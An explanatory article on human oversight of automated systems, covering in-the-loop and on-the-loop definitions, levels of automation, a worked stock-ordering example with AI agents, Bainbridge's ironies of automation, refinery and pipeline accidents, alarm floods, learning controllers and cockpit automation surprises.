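# Human oversight of industrial autonomous systems: operator handover, automation surprise and AI agents in procurement

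## What human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop mean

Human oversight of industrial autonomous systems is the work people do to approve, monitor and correct machines that otherwise run a process by themselves, such as a chemical reaction, the cruise phase of a flight or the weekly ordering of stock for a chain of shops. Engineers and psychologists have studied this work for decades, and much of their research takes up Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Companies now hand purchasing tasks to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out several steps and use software tools to reach a goal. The older research, if its terms are clearly defined, can help settle who should be able to stop an agent's purchase, and until when.

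Most of the discussion uses two terms, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose a company's ordering software calculates on Monday morning that the warehouse needs 250 boxes of work gloves, but the buyer is at home ill. If the order needs the buyer's approval, the buyer is in the loop, and the supplier receives no order. If the software sends the order at noon unless the buyer cancels it, the buyer is on the loop, and the order goes out. In fully autonomous operation, the order also goes out, but nobody can stop it before it takes effect.

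*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) formally defines both terms. A person is in the loop if the decision process cannot produce an output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces an output by default but they can prevent, change or override it. The paper calls the first a gate and the second a switch. How carefully the person reviews the decision does not affect the classification. A compulsory signature is a gate even if the signatory never reads the page, and a buyer who studies every order is still a switch if orders go through by default.

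Baum and Laux distinguish watching in real time, reviewing periodically and setting limits in advance, and count all three as being on the loop. Oversight is "synchronous" in their sense if the person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes. A batch of orders held for an evening review therefore qualifies, but a weekly audit of orders already sent does not. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people who reviewed an AI system periodically, accordingly classes its setting as asynchronous. An asynchronous reviewer can correct the ordering process, but the system acted fully autonomously on each order already sent.

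### Where the terms come from

The "loop" was originally the feedback loop of control engineering, in which a controller measures a process, compares the reading with a goal and makes adjustments. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to a 1965 report for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who divided control systems into those with a human in them and those without.

*Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon as one that does so under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon as one that needs no human input. It also treats a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is nominally on the loop but supervises too little to have any effect. Similarly, a buyer in a purchasing department who has ten minutes to veto any of 4,000 orders is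 only nominally on the loop. On-the-loop control was attractive because it allowed faster decisions. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, in US Senate testimony quoted by DiNapoli, wanted to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop so that decisions would come fast enough to matter.

The phrase has a different history in machine learning, where the human in the loop may be an annotator. The learning system repeatedly selects the examples it is least certain about for the annotator to label. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these meanings now apply together to the user of an AI agent, who has to prevent harm as a pilot does, authorise consequential actions as a weapons operator does, and supply data for further training.

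Usage is inconsistent. In the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 of 2012, "autonomous" weapon systems include those under human supervision, as *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, points out. The department kept that definition when it revised the directive, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" for a person who can review and steer an agent as it works, which the do-nothing test would class as on the loop unless the agent stops and waits. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) applies both terms to a system's whole life, from requirements to governance. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that many so-called human-in-the-loop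 systems are really "AI-in-the-loop", because a person makes the decisions and the AI only advises. It keeps "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively, which is close to the reverse of the military usage.

DiNapoli thinks the Defense Department should drop these terms altogether. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Baum and Laux accept that the label depends on which process one picks, so the objection applies less to their test than to loose uses of "the loop". Still, anyone who uses the terms needs to name the decision first. A purchasing manager may be in the loop for the choice of glove supplier and on the loop for each weekly order. DiNapoli also complains that the terms set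 no threshold for the quality of human involvement, which is harder to answer. A buyer who approves everything unread passes the do-nothing test, because it only identifies where a person stands in the process.

The distinction matters in practice because companies expect to move from one arrangement to the other. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human-in-the-loop as the current default, and many expected a shift to human-on-the-loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

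### Supervisory control, levels and stages

Before the loop vocabulary spread, engineers used a broader term, supervisory control, for the on-the-loop role. It means setting goals for an automated controller, watching it and correcting it, instead of running the process by hand. One example is an experimental manipulator arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded the positions for gripping and turning and set a force threshold. The arm turned the nut, pulled, and repeated the cycle as long as the resistance stayed above the threshold. The operator could take the control stick or press a stop button at any moment.

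*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) gives a ten-level scale for dividing such work between person and computer. Later writers usually reproduce a condensed version of its three-page table. The table below applies that version to the glove order.

| Level | What the computer does | The glove order | If the buyer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The buyer counts the stock, works out a quantity and writes the order | No order |
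| 2 | Lists all the options | The software lists every supplier and pack size | No order |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows three combinations of supplier and quantity | No order |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests 250 boxes; the buyer places the order | No order |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion on approval | The buyer clicks and the software sends the order | No order |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time for a veto | It sends the order at noon unless the buyer cancels | Order goes out |
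| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It sends the order and emails a confirmation | Order goes out |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | It sends the order; the buyer can look it up | Order goes out |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it | It sends the order and reports only the cases its rules pick out | Order goes out |
| 10 | Acts with no part for the person | It sends the order; the buyer has no view of it and no control | Order goes out |

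Baum and Laux identify the step from level 5 to level 6 of the scale as the point where the buyer no longer has to approve an action but can still stop it. From level 7 upward, the levels differ mostly in how much the buyer learns afterwards, and they don't specify whether the buyer can still undo the action. At level 7, a buyer whose supplier accepts cancellations until four o'clock is still on the loop for that order, but if the supplier accepts no cancellations, nobody is on the loop.

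A single level is also too coarse to describe most real systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the glove example, scanners and stock records supply the information without the buyer's help, and the software makes the forecast alone. The software then suggests a quantity, which puts the third stage at level 4. If the buyer types that quantity into the supplier's website, the last stage is at level 1. Replacing the typing with an "approve" button automates the last stage almost completely and leaves the first three unchanged. In both versions, the buyer first gets involved at the third stage, after any error in the data or the forecast has already affected the suggested quantity.

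Parasuraman and his co-authors also warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work, so the first criteria in their model are a design's effects on the operator, such as workload and loss of skill. Intermediate levels of automation have long appealed to designers as a way to keep operators involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored this idea in a control task.

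### One order, from forecast to delivery

A replenishment system is software that forecasts demand and computes when and how much stock to order. It forecasts demand for each item from past sales or usage, adjusting for known seasonal patterns and promotions. It then calculates an order quantity from the forecast and the stock record and rounds it to the supplier's pack size. The order goes to a buyer for approval or, in many firms, straight to the supplier if its value is below some limit. The supplier confirms the order and ships the goods. Warehouse staff count the goods and book them in, which updates the stock record used for the next calculation.

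Suppose the forecast demand for the gloves is 200 boxes a week and the supplier needs three weeks to deliver (the lead time). The company orders once a week, so today's order has to last until next week's order arrives, four weeks from now. Expected demand over those four weeks is 800 boxes.

Forecasts can be wrong, so the company also holds a safety stock. If the weekly error has a standard deviation of 40 boxes and each week's error is independent of the others, the standard deviation of the total error over four weeks is 40 × √4, or 80 boxes. The company holds twice that amount, or 160 boxes. If the errors are normally distributed, this is enough in roughly 98 of 100 four-week periods. The warehouse has 310 boxes, and 400 more are on their way from earlier orders.

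Safety stock = 2 × 40 × √4 = 160

Target stock = 200 × 4 + 160 = 960

Order quantity = 960 − (310 + 400) = 250

Small errors in the inputs can lead to large errors in the order. Suppose the forecast treats one customer's large one-off purchase last month as a trend and rises by 100 boxes to 300 a week. The target becomes 1,360 and the order 650, an increase of 400 boxes, because the formula multiplies the forecast by four. Or suppose the forecast is right, but someone booked in a pallet of 200 boxes that never arrived. The warehouse then holds 110 boxes and the right order is 450, but the software still proposes 250.

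### What the buyer has to notice

Whether a buyer catches either error depends on situation awareness, the researchers' term for perceiving what is happening in a process, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. To catch the inflated forecast, the buyer has to see that 650 is unusual, connect it with the one-off sale and foresee a full warehouse next month. The missing pallet is much harder to catch because an order for 250 looks like any other week's, and nothing on the screen contradicts it. Only someone who walks past the shelf or hears from the warehouse can notice the error.

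Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss problems it fails to flag. A buyer shows this bias by remembering the one-off sale but approving 650 anyway, assuming the system has allowed for it, or by believing that stock is fine because no warning has appeared. Complacency means failing to check the system's work, as when a buyer stops opening the page with the stock details after months of sensible proposals. The two often occur together, and Mitchell and colleagues list both among the obstacles to overseeing AI agents. They also list anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

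Baum and Laux treat the independence of the person's judgement as a separate dimension from position in the loop. A buyer who knows the warehouse only through the software's screens is badly placed to check the software at either level 5 or level 6, because they have no other way to reach a figure.

### Where an AI agent enters, and where a person can stop it

Ordinary replenishment software applies a fixed calculation, and anyone who has the inputs can recalculate the 250. An AI agent can act at almost any point in the chain. It might read a supplier's emails and update the lead time, revise the forecast, compare offers, fill in and send the order, or look for another source when a delivery is late. Mitchell and colleagues observe that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions in advance, because people use agents for their flexibility. They also describe agents that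 call a real tool with the wrong parameters, which in purchasing could mean ordering 250 pallets instead of 250 boxes.

An early mistake can cause damage that surfaces later. If an agent misreads an email and changes the lead time from three weeks to six, the order has to cover seven weeks, which raises safety stock to 212, target stock to 1,612 and the order to 902. A buyer who must approve the order is in the loop for the order but not for the lead time change, which nobody had to approve. The approval screen may show a quantity calculated correctly from the wrong lead time.

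A person can intervene at several points in the purchasing process, and intervening later costs more. Before the agent starts, a manager can cap its spending, restrict it to approved suppliers and deny it permission to change lead times. Before the agent sends an order, a buyer can reject it. Once the order is sent, the buyer can cancel it until the supplier dispatches the goods, if the supplier's terms allow. After dispatch, the company can only refuse the goods or return them, and will probably have to pay to do so. A weekly review comes too late to stop the gloves that have already shipped, but the reviewer can correct the lead time before the next order.

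Requiring approval for everything would undo much of the saving, so designers tend towards a hybrid. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* describes this hybrid, in which agents make most routine decisions and people handle exceptions and high-risk cases. Its success depends heavily on how the system recognises an exception. A rule that holds every glove order above 500 boxes would catch the orders for 902 and 650 but miss the order for 250, which was based on a pallet nobody received.

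## Process plants, from Bainbridge's control room to self-learning controllers

In a process plant, materials such as crude oil flow through heated vessels and pipes, and controllers hold each temperature, pressure and level near a target. Designers usually automate normal running and leave the exceptions to a person, much as in the hybrid arrangement for AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what this division of work demands of the person. Its central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more its operator's contribution may matter, when one would expect the opposite.

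Designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. Bainbridge considered designers' own errors a major source of operating problems, although she noted that people who had collected figures on these errors were reluctant to publish them. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator gets the remaining tasks, which can be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them.

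### What the operator loses

Taking over a process by hand requires physical skill. Bainbridge cites studies, collected by Edwards and Lees in 1974, of operators moving a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators used the fewest actions and brought the output quickly and smoothly to the new level, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. Someone who knows how a process responds can make the right adjustment without waiting to see its effect. A novice has to act, wait for the reading and correct, and in a slow process may correct again before the first change has taken effect.

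These skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who now only monitors may control the plant like a novice. If the readings swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. The studies compared novices with experts, so they are only indirect evidence that skills deteriorate. Later researchers measured skill loss directly in pilots and doctors.

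Diagnosing a fault also takes knowledge of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge thought that operators develop this knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing what happens. People also recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. When she wrote, former manual operators were monitoring many of the automated plants, and she reported a concern that these plants depended on skills the next generation of operators would never acquire.

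Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Operators keep in mind the predictions and decisions they expect to need, rather than raw readings, and this picture takes time to build. In manually controlled plants, they might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to a failure in an automated plant doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information. People who have been monitoring instead of controlling are worse at detecting problems and slower to recover from them, which researchers now call the "out-of-the-loop problem".

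Monitoring itself is difficult. Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even highly motivated people to watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step, and they missed more of them as the session went on. This decline doesn't show that effective watching is impossible, and plant operators do more than watch one dial, but it does make watching a poor safeguard against a fault that appears once a year. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. Alarms can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm breaks.

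Checking a computer's decisions is harder than checking a gauge. The computer may weigh more variables than the operator can follow, and weigh them faster, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, the operator has no better standard for judging its decisions.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a controller keeps the level in a tank constant by adjusting an inlet valve. If the tank starts to leak, the controller opens the valve further and the level stays on target. An operator watching the level sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall, by which time the leak is large. Replenishment software can hide theft in the same way. If gloves are stolen and regular counts correct the stock record, the software orders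 replacements and the shelf stays full.

Monitoring also affects operators' morale. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She thought monitoring was among the worst jobs because it is boring and carries responsibility, but gives people no chance to acquire the skill that the responsibility requires. In a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues (1979), operators reported less stress and better health where the process was easy to control and information about it was coherent. These were only correlations, and good automatic control was associated with the same benefits as manual control.

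### Bainbridge's remedies

The right remedy depends partly on how fast a plant can fail and what it costs to stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. If the process can safely wait several minutes, an operator has time to diagnose the problem and shut it down by hand. For failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said the plant should not be built. For somewhat slower failures, operators can buy time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. Most purchasing can safely wait. Holding an order for gloves until the afternoon, for example, does little harm.

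To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Written procedures cannot cover such faults either, and she found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to provide intelligence. The most successful automated plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

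Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events that need a quick response, if necessary with further alarms to monitor them, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse people. The automatic equipment should also detect unusual movements, such as the steadily opening valve in the leaking tank, and should fail obviously instead of deteriorating gradually. Where operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient.

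Some remedies can make matters worse. Artificially raising the computer's failure rate would keep operators alert, but they would stop trusting the computer. In a study that Ephrath described in 1980, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Ephrath and Young (1981) found that people performed better with manual control when handling a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge concluded that computer help is most useful when the workload is high.

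### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed a plant upset in which operators faced a misleading valve signal and too many alarms. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated. According to its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units that morning. Lightning started a fire at the crude distillation unit, which supplied the Pembroke Cracking Company's plant on the site, and the unit shut down. During the morning, all the Pembroke units shut down except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Staff tried to keep the cracker running when they should have shut it down.

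Pumps were sending liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could only escape through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which normally carries waste gas away for burning. A drum on that line separates liquid from gas, but the flare system could not handle so much liquid. The drum's outlet pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which ignited some 110 metres away and exploded about five hours after the disturbances began. The explosion had disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, which they did until the evening of 26 July.

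The operators' screens showed neither the true position of the valve nor an overview of the process. A display comparing the liquid entering and leaving the vessel would probably have contradicted the valve signal. As with the missing pallet of gloves, people who relied on the screen had little reason to suspect an error.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours before the explosion. In the last minutes, a new alarm sounded every few seconds. HSE found that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but it also blamed poor maintenance and a plant modification that the company had made without assessing the possible consequences. Better alarms alone might therefore not have prevented the accident.

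### Alarm floods and the standards that followed

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage them, according to guidance from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers. Floods occur partly because engineers choose alarm limits one at a time. Each limit may be sensible by itself, but if a pump stops, the flow, pressure and level in several vessels can cross their limits within seconds, each setting off its own alarm when the operator has the least time to read them.

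Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators dealt with at least three or four hundred alarms a day. After one incident, Esso's investigators counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. The guide most widely used in the industry, Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, or 72 in a 12-hour shift. It recommends fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Human Factors 101 notes that many hazardous sites would struggle to meet these benchmarks.

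In 2000 HSE published a free information sheet on alarm handling for the chemical industry (Process Engineering, *HSE sounds the alarm*, 2000). EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems*, is now in its fourth edition (2024). Two international standards, ISA 18.2 and IEC 62682, are aligned with the guide, according to PECM's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*.

Under HSE's principles, every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Engineers can therefore question any alarm that requires no action. The same test would suit the list of exceptions that procurement software gives a buyer. If the software flags 300 orders every morning and the buyer has no defined response to most of them, the few that matter are easy to miss. Even if the list is short, the buyer may not understand what is on it.

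### Later accidents and falling accident rates

In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms sounded almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, but the operators misunderstood them for more than 17 hours. They thought the alarms came from a column separation, a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline rises and falls with the land. The usual response is to raise the pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, and forced more oil out of the rupture. The supervisors they called in accepted the wrong diagnosis. Finally an employee at the site told them what had happened. The spill exceeded 800,000 gallons, and the company spent over $1 billion on the clean-up.

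In a 2017 tribute that reuses the 1983 paper's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch cites this accident to argue that the ironies remain unresolved. He had taken part in the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. He connects the supervisors' mistake with Bainbridge's warning that a supervisor whose relevant knowledge is out of date cannot take over either. The operators had trained on simulators, but the exercises had become routine and did not prepare them for the rupture.

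He also describes a cruise ship accident that closely matches her account of a bad takeover. The captain and the staff captain had entered the wrong sea conditions into the automated navigation system, and the ship began to wander. To silence the resulting alarms, they raised the limit on how far the system could turn the rudder, which made the wandering worse. They then handed over to the second mate, who did not know about these settings. When the turns grew larger, he switched to manual steering, as operators usually learn to do, but his corrections made the ship swing more and more. It heeled 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

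Strauch adds an irony that was less visible in 1983. Designers keep adding functions, and companies can't afford to teach all of them, so operators can qualify on a system without fully understanding it. On the ship, the captain was trying to learn about the navigation system from the staff captain, who knew less about it than he believed.

These accidents show how takeovers fail but not how often, because accident reports leave out the occasions when an operator noticed a fault in time to prevent an accident. Strauch concedes that accidents have become less frequent in air transport, refineries and nuclear power stations, and credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight and improved training. This does not refute Bainbridge, since a plant that fails less often can be safer overall while giving its operators less practice for the failures that remain. But it shows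 that companies can reduce the harm without resolving the ironies. Strauch doubts that anyone will resolve them soon, because no developer can guarantee a system without faults, so regulators and the public will continue to require human operators.

### Objections to the usual remedies

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) think in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that the usual remedies are part of the problem. They say the profession that studies how people work with machines relies on training, procedures, design and automation to control variation in human performance, yet systems mostly function because people vary what they do to make up for gaps in the design.

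Hollnagel and Dekker argue that training often restricts people to doing exactly what the system requires. Procedures describe "work-as-imagined", the job as managers and designers think people do it, which always differs from "work-as-done". They cite evidence that departing from the rules can be safer in unusual situations, because the rules were not written for them.

On design, they cite a 1996 study by Cook and Woods of new patient monitors in operating theatres. Before each operation, staff had to plug in the cables, label the channels, reset the sensors to zero and arrange the screen so they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although they had to recreate it every time. A manager who saw only the finished screen could easily have credited the equipment with work the staff had done.

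Hollnagel and Dekker argue that further automation rests on the mistaken assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing anything else. The machine also recognises only the inputs its designers foresaw, so people have to behave more like machines to use it.

The Marshall operators applied a procedure to a problem it was not meant for, which supports the criticism of procedures. The second mate's steering is a harder case, because switching to manual was reasonable, but he adapted without understanding what was wrong and made the swings worse. People need knowledge and practice to adapt well, which is why Bainbridge wanted training in general strategies. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variation has to stay within acceptable limits, but they do not say how to set them. Their most practical suggestion is to ask workers what gets in their way and why they work as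 they do. In a purchasing department, this might reveal that buyers routinely add a week to one supplier's stated lead time, which an AI agent would not do unless told to.

### Controllers that learn

Conventional plant controllers follow rules that engineers wrote. Some newer ones learn from operating data or by trial and error, and engineers may find it hard to explain why such a controller opened a particular valve. This makes it even harder for an operator to check the controller's decisions.

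Google used machine learning to cool its data centres, first with people in the loop and later on the loop. In 2016 its system recommended settings for equipment such as pumps and chillers, and operators reviewed and applied them. Operators found this laborious, and by 2018 Google had given the system direct control. Every few minutes it took sensor readings, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits.

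The AI system discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The data centre's own control system then checked each instruction against limits the operators had set. Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the cooling equipment to its ordinary automatic rules. Google reported large energy savings that grew over the first months as the AI system collected more data.

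This design avoids part of the handover problem because a simpler automatic controller takes over, so nobody has to run the cooling by hand. It works only as long as the simpler controller is adequate and engineers maintain it. The limits can block a dangerous setting, but they allow one that is merely wasteful or that compensates for a slowly failing pump. Purchasing software could similarly fall back on the fixed replenishment formula for the glove order if the AI agent failed, but the formula would still need a correct lead time.

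Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, automated a task that earlier systems had left to operators. At a chemical plant in Japan, operators adjusted the valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point, by hand because conventional automation could not cope well with disturbances such as changes in the weather. Yokogawa's controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score of the results. Engineers trained it on a simulator before connecting it to the column. In early 2022 it ran the valves continuously for several weeks, within the safety functions of the plant's existing control system. Yokogawa reported that the product met its specifications and the column used less energy, and the plant later adopted the controller for regular use.

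Bainbridge argued that operators were left with the tasks designers could not automate. Here a learning system took over one of those tasks, and its current supervisors learned the job by doing it. Their successors will not have that experience unless the plant gives them time to operate the valves or practise on a simulator.

Such controllers have since spread to larger sites. In 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Saudi Aramco announced that several of them were working at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Government agencies have also begun to issue guidance on AI in industrial control. Much of the public evidence comes from the companies that sell or use the technology, and it mostly concerns energy, product quality and reduced manual work. To find out whether operators can still take over, a plant would have to test how well they run the column by hand after a year or two of watching the controller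 do it.

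## Airline cockpits and automation surprise

Plant operators usually have to step in because something has failed, but airline pilots sometimes have to step in when every component works, because the autopilot is following an instruction they do not know they gave. Researchers call it an automation surprise when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists the questions pilots ask when this happens, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

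### How a surprise arises

An autopilot's mode determines what target it flies to and how. One mode holds an altitude, another holds a chosen rate of descent, and others follow a route stored in the flight management system, the computer where pilots enter the flight plan. The same action can have different effects in different modes. Someone who acts as if the system were in one mode when it is in another makes a mode error.

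Cockpit automation can change modes without a pilot pressing a button at that moment. Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, explain that a pilot can arm a mode, which then engages by itself when a condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. The system can also change mode with no instruction, for example to keep the aircraft below its maximum speed. The change may come minutes after the pilot last thought about the setting, or without the pilot having thought about it.

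The cockpit displays the change inconspicuously, in a strip at the top of each pilot's main display that shows the current modes as short codes. Albano and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which pilots typically spent less than 5% of their viewing time on this strip. Other research they cite suggests that this is not simply carelessness, because pilots learn to recognise a new mode from the movement of the throttles, the thrust readings and the behaviour of the aircraft, and they are usually right. The habit fails when a mode change has no immediate effect they can see or feel.

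If an aircraft descending along its stored path meets a stronger tailwind than forecast, it gains speed. At a set limit, the system stops holding the path and starts holding the speed, and the mode display changes from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD". The aircraft then drifts away from the path, but pilots who missed the change still expect it to cross the next point at the required height.

Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover they have misunderstood the automation when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. They seldom discover it from the displays. By then there may be too little time to recover. Woods and Sarter argue that the risk is greatest when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, its users do not fully understand it, and it gives weak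 feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings reviewed this research in *Automation Surprises* (1997). As Albano and colleagues summarise it, pilots of simpler aircraft had to do something for an error to occur, but a mode on a modern aircraft can carry out a long sequence of actions once it starts, so pilots can go wrong by failing to intervene. Barshi's *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024) gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed into Soviet airspace. The autopilot had probably stayed in the mode that holds a heading instead of switching to the one that follows the planned route, and the crew did not notice.

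### The Strasbourg accident

A mode error can also start when a pilot turns a single knob. On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg when it hit a mountainside, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The planned descent angle was 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft had been descending at about 3,300 feet per minute.

A320 pilots set the angle and the rate of descent with the same knob and read both in the same small window. A separate button switched between the two modes. In angle mode, the window showed 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". In rate mode, it left out the last two digits and showed 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

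The two settings produce very different descents. The rate of descent is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle. At 145 knots, a plausible approach speed, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet per minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058:

Rate of descent = 14,700 × 0.058 ≈ 850 feet per minute

An aircraft set to "-33" in rate mode therefore comes down almost four times as fast as one set to "-3.3" in angle mode.

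The investigators could not prove that the crew had confused the two, but they thought confusion over the mode was among the most likely explanations. They considered others, including a wrongly chosen number and a fault in the control panel. The crew were also busy with a change to their planned approach, and the aircraft had no system to warn them that they were close to the ground. Airbus later changed the window to show the rate in full, as "-3300".

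That change makes this particular confusion less likely. Woods and Sarter accept that such local fixes can help, but warn that they do not address the general problem. In what they call a "going sour" accident, a minor event leads through a series of small misunderstandings to a disaster that the crew could have prevented at several points. Investigators can later find a small fix for each point, but the next accident develops through a different series of misunderstandings.

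### What pilots know about their automation

Sarter and Woods studied pilots through surveys, incident reports and simulated flights. In an experiment published in 1994, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated route containing events designed to test their knowledge of the flight management system. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but they showed gaps in their knowledge in unusual situations where time was short.

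In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe measured such gaps with a questionnaire. They described five events in which a working autopilot had surprised its crew, and asked each airline pilot to explain three of them. 178 questionnaires were complete enough to use. The last column of the table shows, for each event, the share of pilots who gave only acceptable explanations.

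| What the pilots did | What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a sharp turn to join the radio beam aligned with the runway | Flew through the beam and tried to rejoin it from the other side | The angle and speed were too great for the turns the autopilot may make | 83% |
| Selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was about to level off from a climb | Kept climbing | It had already entered a mode for levelling off, which did not respond to the new setting | 49% |
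| Selected a turn immediately after take-off | Flew straight on | The autopilot holds the take-off track until it reaches a certain height | 48% |
| Entered a change of runway during the approach | Stayed on its old heading | The change left a gap in the stored flight plan | 29% |
| Programmed a descent with height limits along the way | Missed the limits | Whether it can meet them depends on speed, height and position, in a calculation the pilots can't see | 21% |

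The pilots were best at explaining events in which the autopilot faced the same problem as a person flying by hand, such as overshooting after turning too late at high speed. They were worst at explaining events that depended on stored data and hidden calculations. Neither years of flying nor hours in automated aircraft predicted who could explain the events, so experience alone does not seem to teach pilots how the automation works. Explaining an event at a desk is different from handling it in the air. A pilot may know how to recover from a missed descent without knowing its cause, but will struggle to predict when it will happen again.

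Airline training may be part of the reason. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. When training methods improved, competition pushed airlines to shorten the courses instead of teaching more in the same time.

### How often surprises happen

Most automation surprises do no harm. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three a year. The aircraft ended up in an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude, in fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed. They estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

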